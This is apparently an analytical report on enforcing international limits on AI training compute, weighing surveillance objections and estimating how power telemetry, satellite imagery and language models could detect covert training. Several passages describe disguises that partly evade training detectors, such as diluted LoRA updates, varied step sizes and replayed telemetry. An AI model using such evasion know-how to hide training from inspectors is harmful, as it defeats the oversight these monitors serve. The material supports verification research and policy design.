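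This assumes that chips would keep improving at the usual rate under the ban. But chipmakers pay for better factories because they expect to sell more chips, and a treaty that limited production would remove much of that incentive. If chips improved by 6 percent a year, as Rahman assumed they would under the draft treaty, undoing the same price rise would take 41 years. Limiting chip production could delay Barnett's first step by decades, as long as every country with advanced chip factories took part.

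A cap on compute would not stop people from finding better algorithms. Barnett thought that small experiments and ideas shared online drove most algorithmic progress, and that halting it would take a police force that suppressed what we now consider free speech. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. If their results hold generally, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, without anyone policing speech.

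Even if training eventually needs little computing power, small groups with a few AI chips would be able to do it long before people with gaming computers could. Until gaming computers are enough, a government would only need to know who bought AI chips.

### Finding small actors without watching everyone

Governments could restrict the equipment without monitoring its users. Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in his example. Computer chips are somewhere in between, because billions of people own one but nobody can make an advanced one at home. If a state changed what chip factories produced, and did so early enough, most of the old machines would wear out before training AI at home became possible.

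That might take ten or fifteen years, so someone would have to order the change long before the danger was obvious. It also depends on engineers designing a useful home chip that can't train AI, which is doubtful. If either condition fails, Barnett is probably right that only intrusive monitoring could find a person who trains a model alone. Monitoring internet traffic would not be enough, because a single machine can train a model without sending anything. Bostrom's freedom tag avoids this problem because its cameras can see the screen.

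### Would penalties deter cheating?

Barnett compares AI with tax havens. Governments agree that they want to stop tax havens and have tried several times, but havens persist because a small country can gain so much by becoming one. The reward for breaking an AI ban could be much greater. Barnett thinks a country that broke one might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Making every country comply would probably take a world government, and creating one might require wars with countries that refused to join.

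But tax havens also survive because other governments punish them so little. Destroying a cheat's new data centres, as Plan A threatens, would be a much harsher penalty than any tax haven has faced. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* mentions a milder option, sabotage of the kind Israel has used to slow Iran's nuclear programme, but warns that great powers sabotaging each other could end up in a wider conflict.

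Some bans have lasted a long time without a world government. Barnett himself lists human cloning, editing the genes of human embryos and above-ground nuclear tests. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, added the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging but weak evidence, because none required a country to give up anything like the wealth Barnett expects from AI. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Alexander reports that a commenter, Gerald Monroe, pointed out that many countries had built them anyway, while Manheim pointed out that treaties had kept the number of weapons, and of countries that have them, lower than it would otherwise have been.

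A government's temptation to cheat also depends on whether it believes it could control superintelligence. One that expects to lose control has no reason to build it in secret, but a single government that disagrees could be enough to defeat the limit. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step independently, the chance that at least one will approaches certainty as their number grows. Diplomacy and threats might work on all of a dozen capable states. But if ten million people owned a good enough computer and one in a million tried to build superintelligence each year, there would be ten attempts a year.

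Cheating is most attractive under the strictest limits, where missing even one cheat would also be most serious. Plan A's legal ceiling rises over time, so a cheat who in 2035 built an AI as good as the top human experts would have only what others could already buy. Under a complete halt, nobody else would have an AI that capable.

States may also openly leave an agreement. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that verification can't give either state a reason to keep to Plan A as technology, leaders and relative power change. Each side would also have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and trust that inspections were not a cover for spying. A world government could force states to stay, but no arms treaty has had one to enforce it, and several have ended when a member withdrew.

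Even if a lasting limit needed police in every home, it might not need a world government, because each state could police its own citizens, though every state would have to do it. In Bostrom's example of a technology that lets one person start a deadly pandemic, a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, and other states would have good reason to complain. He adds that a single dominant superpower could impose the rules on everyone else. Barnett's phrase "global police state" covers all these possibilities, and the difference might not matter much to someone living under one of them.

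### Would anyone keep such a limit?

In a comment on Barnett's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the last century.

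Alexander also called it silly to worry about world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to turn against the ban once it affects their laptops or gaming computers.

That seems right for today's democracies, and it is a good reply to the fear that a pause would lead to tyranny. But it also implies that the limit wouldn't last, because voters would abandon it at about the time home training became possible. People might accept more surveillance after a disaster than they would today. Bostrom thinks that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, most people would support total surveillance as an urgent priority. Supporters of an AI limit hope to act before any such disaster, when voters would be much less willing.

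Alexander also observes that people a century ago would have said only a very competent police state could stop California from building houses, yet ordinary regulation has nearly done so. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, replies to Barnett similarly, citing industries that regulation held back while other industries kept the economy growing. But nobody can build a house or a nuclear power station in secret. These cases suggest that ordinary regulation could limit large data centres, but they have little bearing on a model that someone trains at home.

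Stein-Perlman also replied that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes short of an indefinite pause. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes slowing AI, which countries can do through ordinary regulation without worldwide agreement, from a long moratorium, which would require unprecedented cooperation. A slowdown of a few years would end long before most of Barnett's steps applied.

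Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he doubted that it would stay brief. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was announced for three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett saw no way to prove a new AI system safe, so a regulator that demanded proof might wait decades. Computing hardware would also accumulate during the pause, so a longer pause would lead to a larger sudden jump in AI abilities when it ended, which would give governments more reason to extend it.

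An extended pause need not be a total ban. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim proposed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. As Alexander describes the plan, the agency would quickly approve small models and new uses of existing ones, and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves. The pause would last only until the agency was ready. Manheim told Barnett that he wanted strong restrictions to continue "forever" on any kind of system that nobody could rigorously show to be safe.

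Companies would have less reason to cheat under such rules, because they could sell any system that passed the tests. But a permanent restriction on unsafe systems is still a permanent limit. Once someone can train an unsafe system at home, Manheim's regulator has the same problem as Barnett's police, unless society can withstand an occasional unapproved model, perhaps with the help of approved ones.

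Alexander did not expect a total stop to last. When he entered the most drastic limits on computing that an online forecasting tool allowed, its forecast for vastly more powerful AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. He thought a total stop might delay such AI by a few decades, after which governments would have to restrict ever simpler computers or accept that it was coming.

### The First and Fourth Amendments

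The argument came up again in 2026 over Plan A, whose limits would be much shorter-lived. In a post quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Ramez Naam, a technology investor and novelist, wrote that the plan's main restrictions "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and the Fourth protects against unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and says that much of the 20th century followed that pattern.

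The search objection is weak for most of the inspections in Plan A. US courts let officials inspect some closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant, but protect homes much more strongly. A data centre full of registered chips is more like a mine than a home. The objection would be much stronger if inspectors questioned employees with lie detectors. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists lie detectors among the technologies worth speeding up, although it acknowledges that they have downsides.

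Naam has a better case on speech. Plan A relies on regulation to slow algorithmic progress, and regulators will sometimes have to decide which ideas researchers may pursue. The plan would also make AI companies publish their research and forbid them to train new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The duty to publish isn't entirely new, since governments already make companies publish financial and safety information.

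Naam prefers independent audits and more transparency. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI progress could suddenly become very fast, that people could lose control of AI, and that AI could plausibly have antisocial aims. He considers China's present oppression of millions of people a greater danger than runaway AI.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what would happen without the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, argues that Naam is comparing Plan A with a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong. In the discussion of *AI 2040: is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan argued that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, which include racing to superintelligence and sabotaging China's AI projects. That is plausible, because the winner of such a race would have AI well suited to watching a population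 and few rivals to stop them. But this worse surveillance is speculative, while the plan's restrictions would be certain.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how powerful AI will soon become. He would oppose the plan if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to it, because people have already ignored several events they used to call alarm bells.

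### Chips and controlled drugs

Alexander responded to such critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares Plan A's chip rules with the US rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also protect their stock from theft and enter every sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, and it sometimes causes shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people who don't make or use the drugs never notice the rules.

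Alexander accepts three drawbacks. AI chips would become one of the most heavily regulated American industries, at around the 95th percentile instead of the middle. That figure is a guess, and his first estimate was the 75th. Governments might also have to tax home computers for a time if production boomed. And after 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but thinks such models might be too expensive to give away by then.

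He also points out that Americans already accept a good deal of monitoring. Their banks know whom they pay, and OpenAI staff can review users' chats. In one case, about a dozen staff debated whether to report a user to the police. The company's leaders decided against it, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would stop AI companies from storing consumers' conversations.

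The comparison with drugs works well for chip factories and large data centres. Alexander notes that AI chips are made in fewer factories than Xanax, and by bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate.

The comparison with the drug database is less reassuring about chips in people's homes, because the database records individual patients, and the equivalent for graphics cards would be a list of who owns which card. The United States already does something similar for a common household product, cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, because home laboratories can turn it into methamphetamine. Since 2006, buyers have had to show identification and sign a log. This hasn't made the country a police state, but the methamphetamine trade continues.

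A strict cap on AI may fail because of one hidden training run, whereas drug regulation can succeed even though some pills go missing. The cap's enforcers would therefore have reason to keep adding checks. Alexander acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to raids without warning, police searches on the street and powerful cartels. Xanax mostly comes from licensed factories, while cocaine comes from many hidden producers. As AI training became cheaper, it would become more like cocaine production.

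Open-weight models are hard to fit into the comparison because anyone can copy one for almost nothing. Plan A would only stop companies from making new ones, and nobody would search computers for old ones. That works as long as every capable company is in a country that has joined the deal. If an outsider released a powerful model, governments would have to tolerate it or try to control what people download. Alexander expects the United States could make foreign companies block American users, as it does now, without building a national firewall. He admits people with some technical skill would get round this. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open weights but drop the duty to publish research, which is meant to stop a few companies from gaining too much power.

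The biggest difference between AI and controlled drugs is that AI becomes several times easier to build every year. Making Xanax at home has not become easier at that rate, so the basic US law on controlled drugs, which dates from 1970, still works in roughly the same way.

### Duration, threshold and progress

Whether Barnett's conclusion follows depends on how long the limit lasts, how much compute the forbidden capability takes and how quickly that amount falls. Like the earlier estimates for home computers, the table assumes that hardware stays as it is now and that a cheat will wait a year for a training run to finish. "Small sites" are those with 16 H100s or fewer, which the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

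| Compute the capability takes today | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Whom inspectors must watch under a 10-year limit | Whom they must watch under a 30-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | Registered sites, then small sites from year 5 | Homes from year 10 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 | Registered sites | Small sites from year 15, homes from year 28 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 3 | Registered sites | Small sites from year 12, homes from year 17 |
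| 10^29 FLOP | 1.5 | Registered sites | Registered sites |

A ten-year limit avoids Barnett's conclusion in every row, though only narrowly in the first. A thirty-year limit avoids it only if progress is slow, and the margin is comfortable only if the dangerous capability also needs far more compute than today's largest models. If chips kept improving or people pooled their home computers, all these dates would come sooner.

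Lowering the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Suppose governments cut the largest legal training run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, a hundredfold reduction. Legal runs would then take about four more years to reach the capability if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or about 11 more if it fell 1.5-fold. But inspectors would have to visit many more sites from the first day, and the lower threshold would not delay the day when a home computer was powerful enough to reach it.

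Even after that day, Barnett's conclusion holds only if most home computers can still train AI and one successful cheat can do irreparable harm. If legal AI systems could contain the damage, governments could treat illegal training as an ordinary crime and accept that police would miss some cases.

The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so it probably falls in the ten-year column. It would come much closer to what Barnett describes if the two governments kept extending it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues might last for decades, and its monitoring would stay out of people's homes only if the compute needed falls slowly. The treaty is meant to keep that decline slow by banning some research and questioning researchers, so it would avoid surveillance of the public by monitoring a profession, possibly for a generation.

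## Which monitoring tasks could a much weaker AI do, and at what cost?

Enforcing a compute limit would produce more evidence than inspectors could read by themselves. Chips report their power use every second, satellites photograph construction sites, and tens of thousands of researchers write code and messages every working day. AI could sort through this evidence, but the limit would defeat its own purpose if enforcing it required an AI that it forbids. Most of the work needs only a much weaker AI, and some of it needs no AI.

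### Weaker than what?

A monitoring AI can be weaker than the systems the rules forbid, today's best models, or the AI a cheater is using. Being weaker is a serious handicap only in the last case.

A monitor can be weaker than the forbidden systems and still be very capable. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep existing models, so its inspectors could use the best models of late 2026. They could also train new models for monitoring. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters could be trained on more than 16 trillion tokens without exceeding the cap, though a run of that size would need approval. Under Plan A, the legal ceiling reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the monitors could improve along with it.

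Inspectors might still prefer models weaker than today's best, because small models are cheaper and run on fewer chips. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows AI prices, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 all cost $0.10 per million input tokens. Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs 80 times as much. The small models are less capable. On an index of many benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Muse Ember scored 36 at its highest setting, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 a few weeks earlier.

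A working cap helps inspectors keep up with cheats. Inspectors can use the strongest AI that the rules allow, and most cheats have nothing stronger, because the main way to get something stronger is to break the cap. A covert project therefore has to buy its chips, build its site and disguise its training with AI no better than the inspectors have. It gains an advantage only after it has trained a better model, so inspectors have to catch it before then. This reasoning fails if a government had already hidden a stronger model when the cap began, or if inspectors use a weaker model for a task where the cheat uses the best legal one.

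### Tasks ranked by the ability they need

| Ability needed | Monitoring tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software, no AI | Counting chips, timing signals, limiting traffic, comparing hashes |
| Narrow classifier | Recognising training from power or chip readings, finding large data centres in satellite images |
| Ordinary language model | Reading purchase records, job advertisements, code and messages |
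| Strong model or person | Deciding whether ambiguous evidence shows an intention to cheat |

Ordinary software can do much of the most important monitoring work. A more intelligent program would not do it more reliably, because the work consists of exact checks, such as whether two hashes match. Slow disks, slow proofs and chips that neither side fully trusts limit these methods, and a more intelligent monitor would not fix any of these problems during an inspection.

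### Recognising training from power use

A narrow classifier sorts one kind of data into a few categories. It can tell training from inference because the two make a chip behave differently. Each training step processes some data, calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights, whereas inference only processes data. Calculating the changes takes about twice as much computation as processing the data, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. Updating the weights moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's power use briefly dips.

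Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among 400 simple decision trees. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work. When the work was not disguised, it was more than 99 percent accurate even on a chip model that was not in its training data.

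Rahman and Tajdari then tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, which is hard to hide partly because the chips have to exchange data. The best disguise mixed occasional small updates into ordinary inference using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to a model. When the attacker also knew how the classifier worked, the classifier caught as little as 43 percent of this training. LoRA adapts an existing model, so the weakness matters more for a rule on fine-tuning than for a cap on large training runs.

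The operator controls the software that produces these readings and could replay old ones while the chip did something else. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

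They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When trained on three of these disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of recordings of the fourth in most cases, but only 48 to 88 percent when the fourth was diluted LoRA. Adding a check for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they might miss training disguised in a completely new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a method that needs no such examples. It recorded an H200's current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. In a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm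 in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is good for one chip but would mean many false alarms across thousands.

The method depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that if 5 percent of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, about 90 seconds, was really training, the monitor could miss one kind of hidden training completely. It would also raise no alarms on permitted work, so nobody would notice the failure. The inspectors would need to know exactly what the chip was doing while they recorded it, perhaps by running approved programs themselves. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial one, and did not test a cheat who adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor.

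A treaty would probably put meters on racks or whole buildings, since a probe on every chip would be hard to install and protect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated readings from such meters. During a large training run, the chips switch about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The timing of this cycle drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a technique used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

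Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. An operator who greatly varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, training this way also took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same quality, which is far below the target of a 70- to 1,000-fold slowdown. The meter is therefore useful mainly for catching the run, since a cheat who expected to escape would readily accept the extra compute.

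| Study | What the monitor reads | Test | Training detected | Detected with the best unfamiliar disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.9% | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cable | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | 94–100% | 48%, or 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | The same current, compared with permitted work | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | 100% | 99.9% |
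| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole facility | Simulation | 96% | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each study tried different disguises, but they are better than experts expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer results suggest it could be a useful layer of verification. But none of the four studies measured a whole data centre, where many jobs share the same power supply. The facility meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle could set it off.

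### Finding data centres in satellite images

Large data centres are fairly easy for a trained analyst to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists signs such as big flat roofs, rows of backup generators, cooling towers with large fans, and an electrical substation. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. These signs vary a good deal. For example, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries the substation may be too.

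*OGNet* (2020) tested a small image classifier on oil facilities, which also have distinctive equipment. On the test images, the classifier found every refinery, and three quarters of the sites it flagged were real. It did much worse across the whole United States. Even after the researchers removed two regions with many false detections, it flagged 1,902 sites, and reviewers found that only 450 were refineries or petroleum terminals. It found only 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases, though it also found six that the databases had missed.

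People can review 1,902 images in a few days, so a classifier with this accuracy would still save a lot of work. The 39 refineries it missed are more worrying, because nobody was trying to hide them. A state with a secret data centre could put the generators inside, build next to a factory or use an existing building.

The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may have no clear signature. The covert project in Plan A's scenario could split its chips among twenty 35-megawatt sites, all below that range.

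A mostly human search can find a large share of the world's AI computing power when owners aren't hiding it. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the best public map, covered an estimated 44 percent of that computing power at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers follow construction in free low-resolution images, then count cooling units and fans in detailed ones to estimate how much power a site can use. The cooling estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI also warned that it might miss more obscure sites, and that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

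Detailed images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering all of China once would cost at least $140 million, so inspectors would probably use the free images to find new construction and buy detailed ones only of those sites. The AI that sorts the images would cost almost nothing by comparison.

Nuclear inspectors have been looking for hidden sites for much longer, and their experience suggests that it is easier for a classifier to find a suspicious building than to tell what it is for. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found no automatic way to determine from images whether a site is making nuclear weapons, because the signs are subtle, deliberately hidden and different at each site. It expects better results as satellites collect more optical and thermal images of the same places. Thermal images might help even more with data centres, which turn nearly all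 their electricity into heat and have to release it. But factories also produce heat, and heat alone doesn't show that a building is being used to train AI.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

### Reading records, code and messages

Some violations would leave traces in text that no narrow classifier could interpret. A remote town might suddenly advertise for network engineers. A pharmaceutical company might buy thousands of AI servers, as one in India did before the chips went on to Russia. Noticing these things requires general knowledge and reading a huge number of dull documents, but not exceptional intelligence. According to Willison, Meta recommends Muse Ember for extracting information and working through long documents.

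A language model could translate documents or link records that use different names for the same company. It could search code for the steps that update a model's weights and pass anything unclear to an expert. Epoch AI already finds many data centres through news reports, permits and existing databases, and a small model could search the same kinds of sources in every country every day.

Measuring how well this would work is much harder. Banks that screen payments for money laundering and AI companies that scan customers' chats for misuse can count their false alerts, but not the violations they missed. Researchers could reliably measure the accuracy of the power classifiers because they ran the hidden training themselves and knew exactly where it was. There seems to be no comparable test of language models looking for a covert AI project in trade records or messages.

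Inspectors could create a test by planting cases. A team could set up a few shell companies, order servers through them, post suspicious job advertisements and count how many of these the monitor found. Until someone does this, claims that ordinary language models could find a covert project from its paperwork are plausible guesses. The models can clearly read the documents, but nobody knows how often a careful smuggler's documents would look different from an honest company's.

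Using AI to read documents could also protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI trusted by both sides could examine a confidential model and report only its conclusion, though they say this would require favourable developments in AI technology. A small model with public weights might suit the job better than a company's best model, because both governments could study it and run identical copies. Inspectors could erase each copy after use, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. But each government would still have to trust that the other had not found a phrase or other trick that made the model approve forbidden code.

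### Judging what people intend

The hardest task is interpreting ambiguous evidence. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague to postpone a job until the inspectors have gone. The engineer may be hiding a training run, or may just not want inspectors around during a long and delicate repair. A small model can flag the message, but interpreting it requires knowing the people, the equipment and the company's habits. A false accusation between the United States and China could also damage the treaty, so somebody has to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

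AI companies already face such decisions. OpenAI staff, for example, debated whether to report a user to the police. They could read the user's chats, but they still had to predict whether the user would kill anyone.

This is the strongest argument for using the best legal AI, with people making the final decision. It would not cost much, because only a few cases would get that far. If a strong model examined 1,000 cases a day and read a million tokens about each, the input would cost $8,000 a day at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The investigators who followed up would cost far more. No one has measured how capable a model must be to judge intent reliably. A government would be unwise to let a model accuse another country without a person making the final decision.

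### What it would cost

Power classifiers take very little computing power to build and run. Rahman and Tajdari needed only about 117 chip-hours of experiments to build theirs. If it checked 20 million chips every 15 seconds, and each check took 10,000 simple comparisons, it would make about 13 billion comparisons a second, which a few ordinary servers could handle. Installing and guarding the sensors would cost much more than analysing their data.

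Language models cost more, and their cost depends on how much text they process. The estimates below are illustrative. They use the current price of $0.10 per million input tokens and leave out the model's output, which costs five times as much per token but would usually be short. The last column assumes a model with 10 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Such a model performs about 20 billion operations per token, and an H100 at 40 percent of its full speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

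| What the AI reads | Tokens a day | Cost a year | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens a day from each of 100,000 researchers | 5 billion | $180,000 | 3 |
| 10 million tokens a day of records from each of 2,200 large data centres | 22 billion | $800,000 | 13 |
| 5,000 tokens a day of messages from each of 8 billion people | 40 trillion | $1.5 billion | 23,000 |
| One image every ten seconds of each of 8 billion people | 17 quadrillion | $630 billion | 10 million |

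Reading the researchers' work would cost about $500 a day. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's higher price, it would cost only about $15 million a year. Each researcher's 50,000 tokens a day is roughly 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours to read, so doing the job without AI would take more than 30,000 full-time readers. The figure of 100,000 researchers is a high estimate, since Scher and colleagues put the number at tens of thousands at most.

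A treaty body could afford the best model that the rules allowed, so saving money is not a good reason to use weak AI to monitor data centres or researchers. It might still choose a weaker model because both sides could inspect it, or because it would fit on a few chips inside a sealed room. Processing the data-centre records in the table would take 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without registering them. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of the records would come from a few owners.

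Bostrom's freedom tag would record everyone continuously. A modest version would take one image every ten seconds. At 250 tokens per image, each person would generate about 2.2 million tokens a day, which would cost $79 per person a year to analyse. Bostrom's estimate that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output looks reasonable, since 1 percent is now about $1.2 trillion, or $150 per person. Analysing the images would take up about half of that, and the rest would have to pay for the devices, data connections and officers. Analysing one image a second would cost ten times as much, well over the 1 percent.

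The price may keep falling. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens, twice the price of its successor, GPT-6 Luna. A limit on chip production would probably slow this decline.

Chips could be a tighter constraint than money. According to Epoch AI, about 20 million H100-equivalents had reached customers by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were running. The surveillance system's ten million would have been more than 60 percent of those running. They would draw about 14 gigawatts, as much as 14 large nuclear reactors produce. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, and the system would need a fifth of it. These shares are rough, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range of about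 a factor of two.

A country would need about one H100 for every 800 people to watch its whole population. China would need 1.75 million. It had about 2 million at the end of 2025, if the 660,000 smuggled ones were a third of its total, so it would have had only about 250,000 left for all other uses of AI. A country of 10 million people would need 12,500, which would fit in one data centre.

Video surveillance of a whole population therefore needs a lot of the hardware that a limit is supposed to restrict, while the monitoring of facilities needs hardly any. A state that built such a surveillance system under a strict limit would have to take the chips from its own companies, and foreign inspectors would probably see them. But this protection depends on what the limit covers and how much hardware it allows. The draft treaty would stop large training runs but still allow inference, which is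 all that surveillance needs. Plan A lets the stock of hardware grow so much that the same ten million chips would be 5 percent of the total at the start of 2029 and less than 0.02 percent in 2034.

Scarce hardware also gives much less protection against simpler surveillance. Cameras that only recognise faces or number plates use far smaller models, and police in many countries already have them. Even with a language model, reading messages takes little computing power. A government that could get hold of everyone's messages worldwide could search them all with about 23,000 H100-equivalents and $1.5 billion a year. That is about 0.1 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and a large state could still obtain that many under any compute limit proposed so far.

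## Where would weaker monitors fail?

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an AI reads the messages of ten million people, ten of whom are secretly helping to train a forbidden model. It catches 99 percent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten violators along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged is guilty.

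Now suppose a monitor with the same error rates checks 5,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. It would raise about five false alarms and almost certainly flag the rule-breaking site, so roughly one alarm in six would be correct. Inspectors could visit all six sites in a week or two. Five thousand is a high estimate, since at most 2,200 sites could have held 10,000 H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025.

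### The number watched

When violations are rare, the number of false alarms is almost exactly the number of people or sites watched multiplied by the false-alarm rate. If that rate is one in 1,000, using the same monitor to watch 100,000 AI researchers instead of ten million people reduces false alarms from 10,000 to 100, though it misses any violator who isn't on the list of researchers. Reducing false alarms to five while still watching ten million people would require a false-alarm rate of one in two million, which is 2,000 times lower.

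Testers would find it hard to show that a monitor was that good. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, a tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 innocent test cases with no false alarms, and showing a rate below one in two million takes six million. Testers would also need about 300 planted violations, with no misses, to support the claim that the monitor catches 99 percent of violations.

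The number of false alarms depends on how often each site is checked, as well as on how many sites there are. The simulated power meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If that rate applies to each five-minute period, meters at 5,000 facilities would raise about 14,400 false alarms a day, more than the ten million people did in a single check. But large training runs last for weeks, so inspectors could wait for an alarm to persist. If they acted only on three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, they would get one or two false alarms a day. The errors would not be fully independent, because a machine whose power use has a rhythm similar to a training run's could keep setting off the same meter, but inspectors would only have to identify that machine once.

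### What a second reviewer changes

A treaty body could have a small model check everything and a stronger model, or a person, review each alarm. Doctors screen for rare diseases in the same way, with a cheap test for everyone and a better test for the people it flags. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewer upholds 95 percent of the correct alarms and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones.

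| | Ten million people, ten violators | 5,000 data centres, one violator |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the first monitor | 10,000 | 5 |
| False alarms left after review | 100 | 0.05 |
| Violators left after review, on average | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| Chance that a remaining alarm is correct | 9% | 95% |

Reviewing the 10,000 people with the second model would cost only about $80,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, if the model read a million tokens about each person. Investigators could then follow up the remaining 109 cases by hand, which makes monitoring ten million people look much more practical than it did in the first calculation.

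Having a second reviewer check the cases the first monitor flags is the best answer to the problem of rare violations, but it depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the first monitor. A biopsy is useful after a scan because it examines the tissue itself. A second model that rereads the same messages may be misled by the same joke or unusual phrase, and it would then dismiss far fewer than 99 percent of the false alarms. The reviewer also can't catch violators the first monitor missed.

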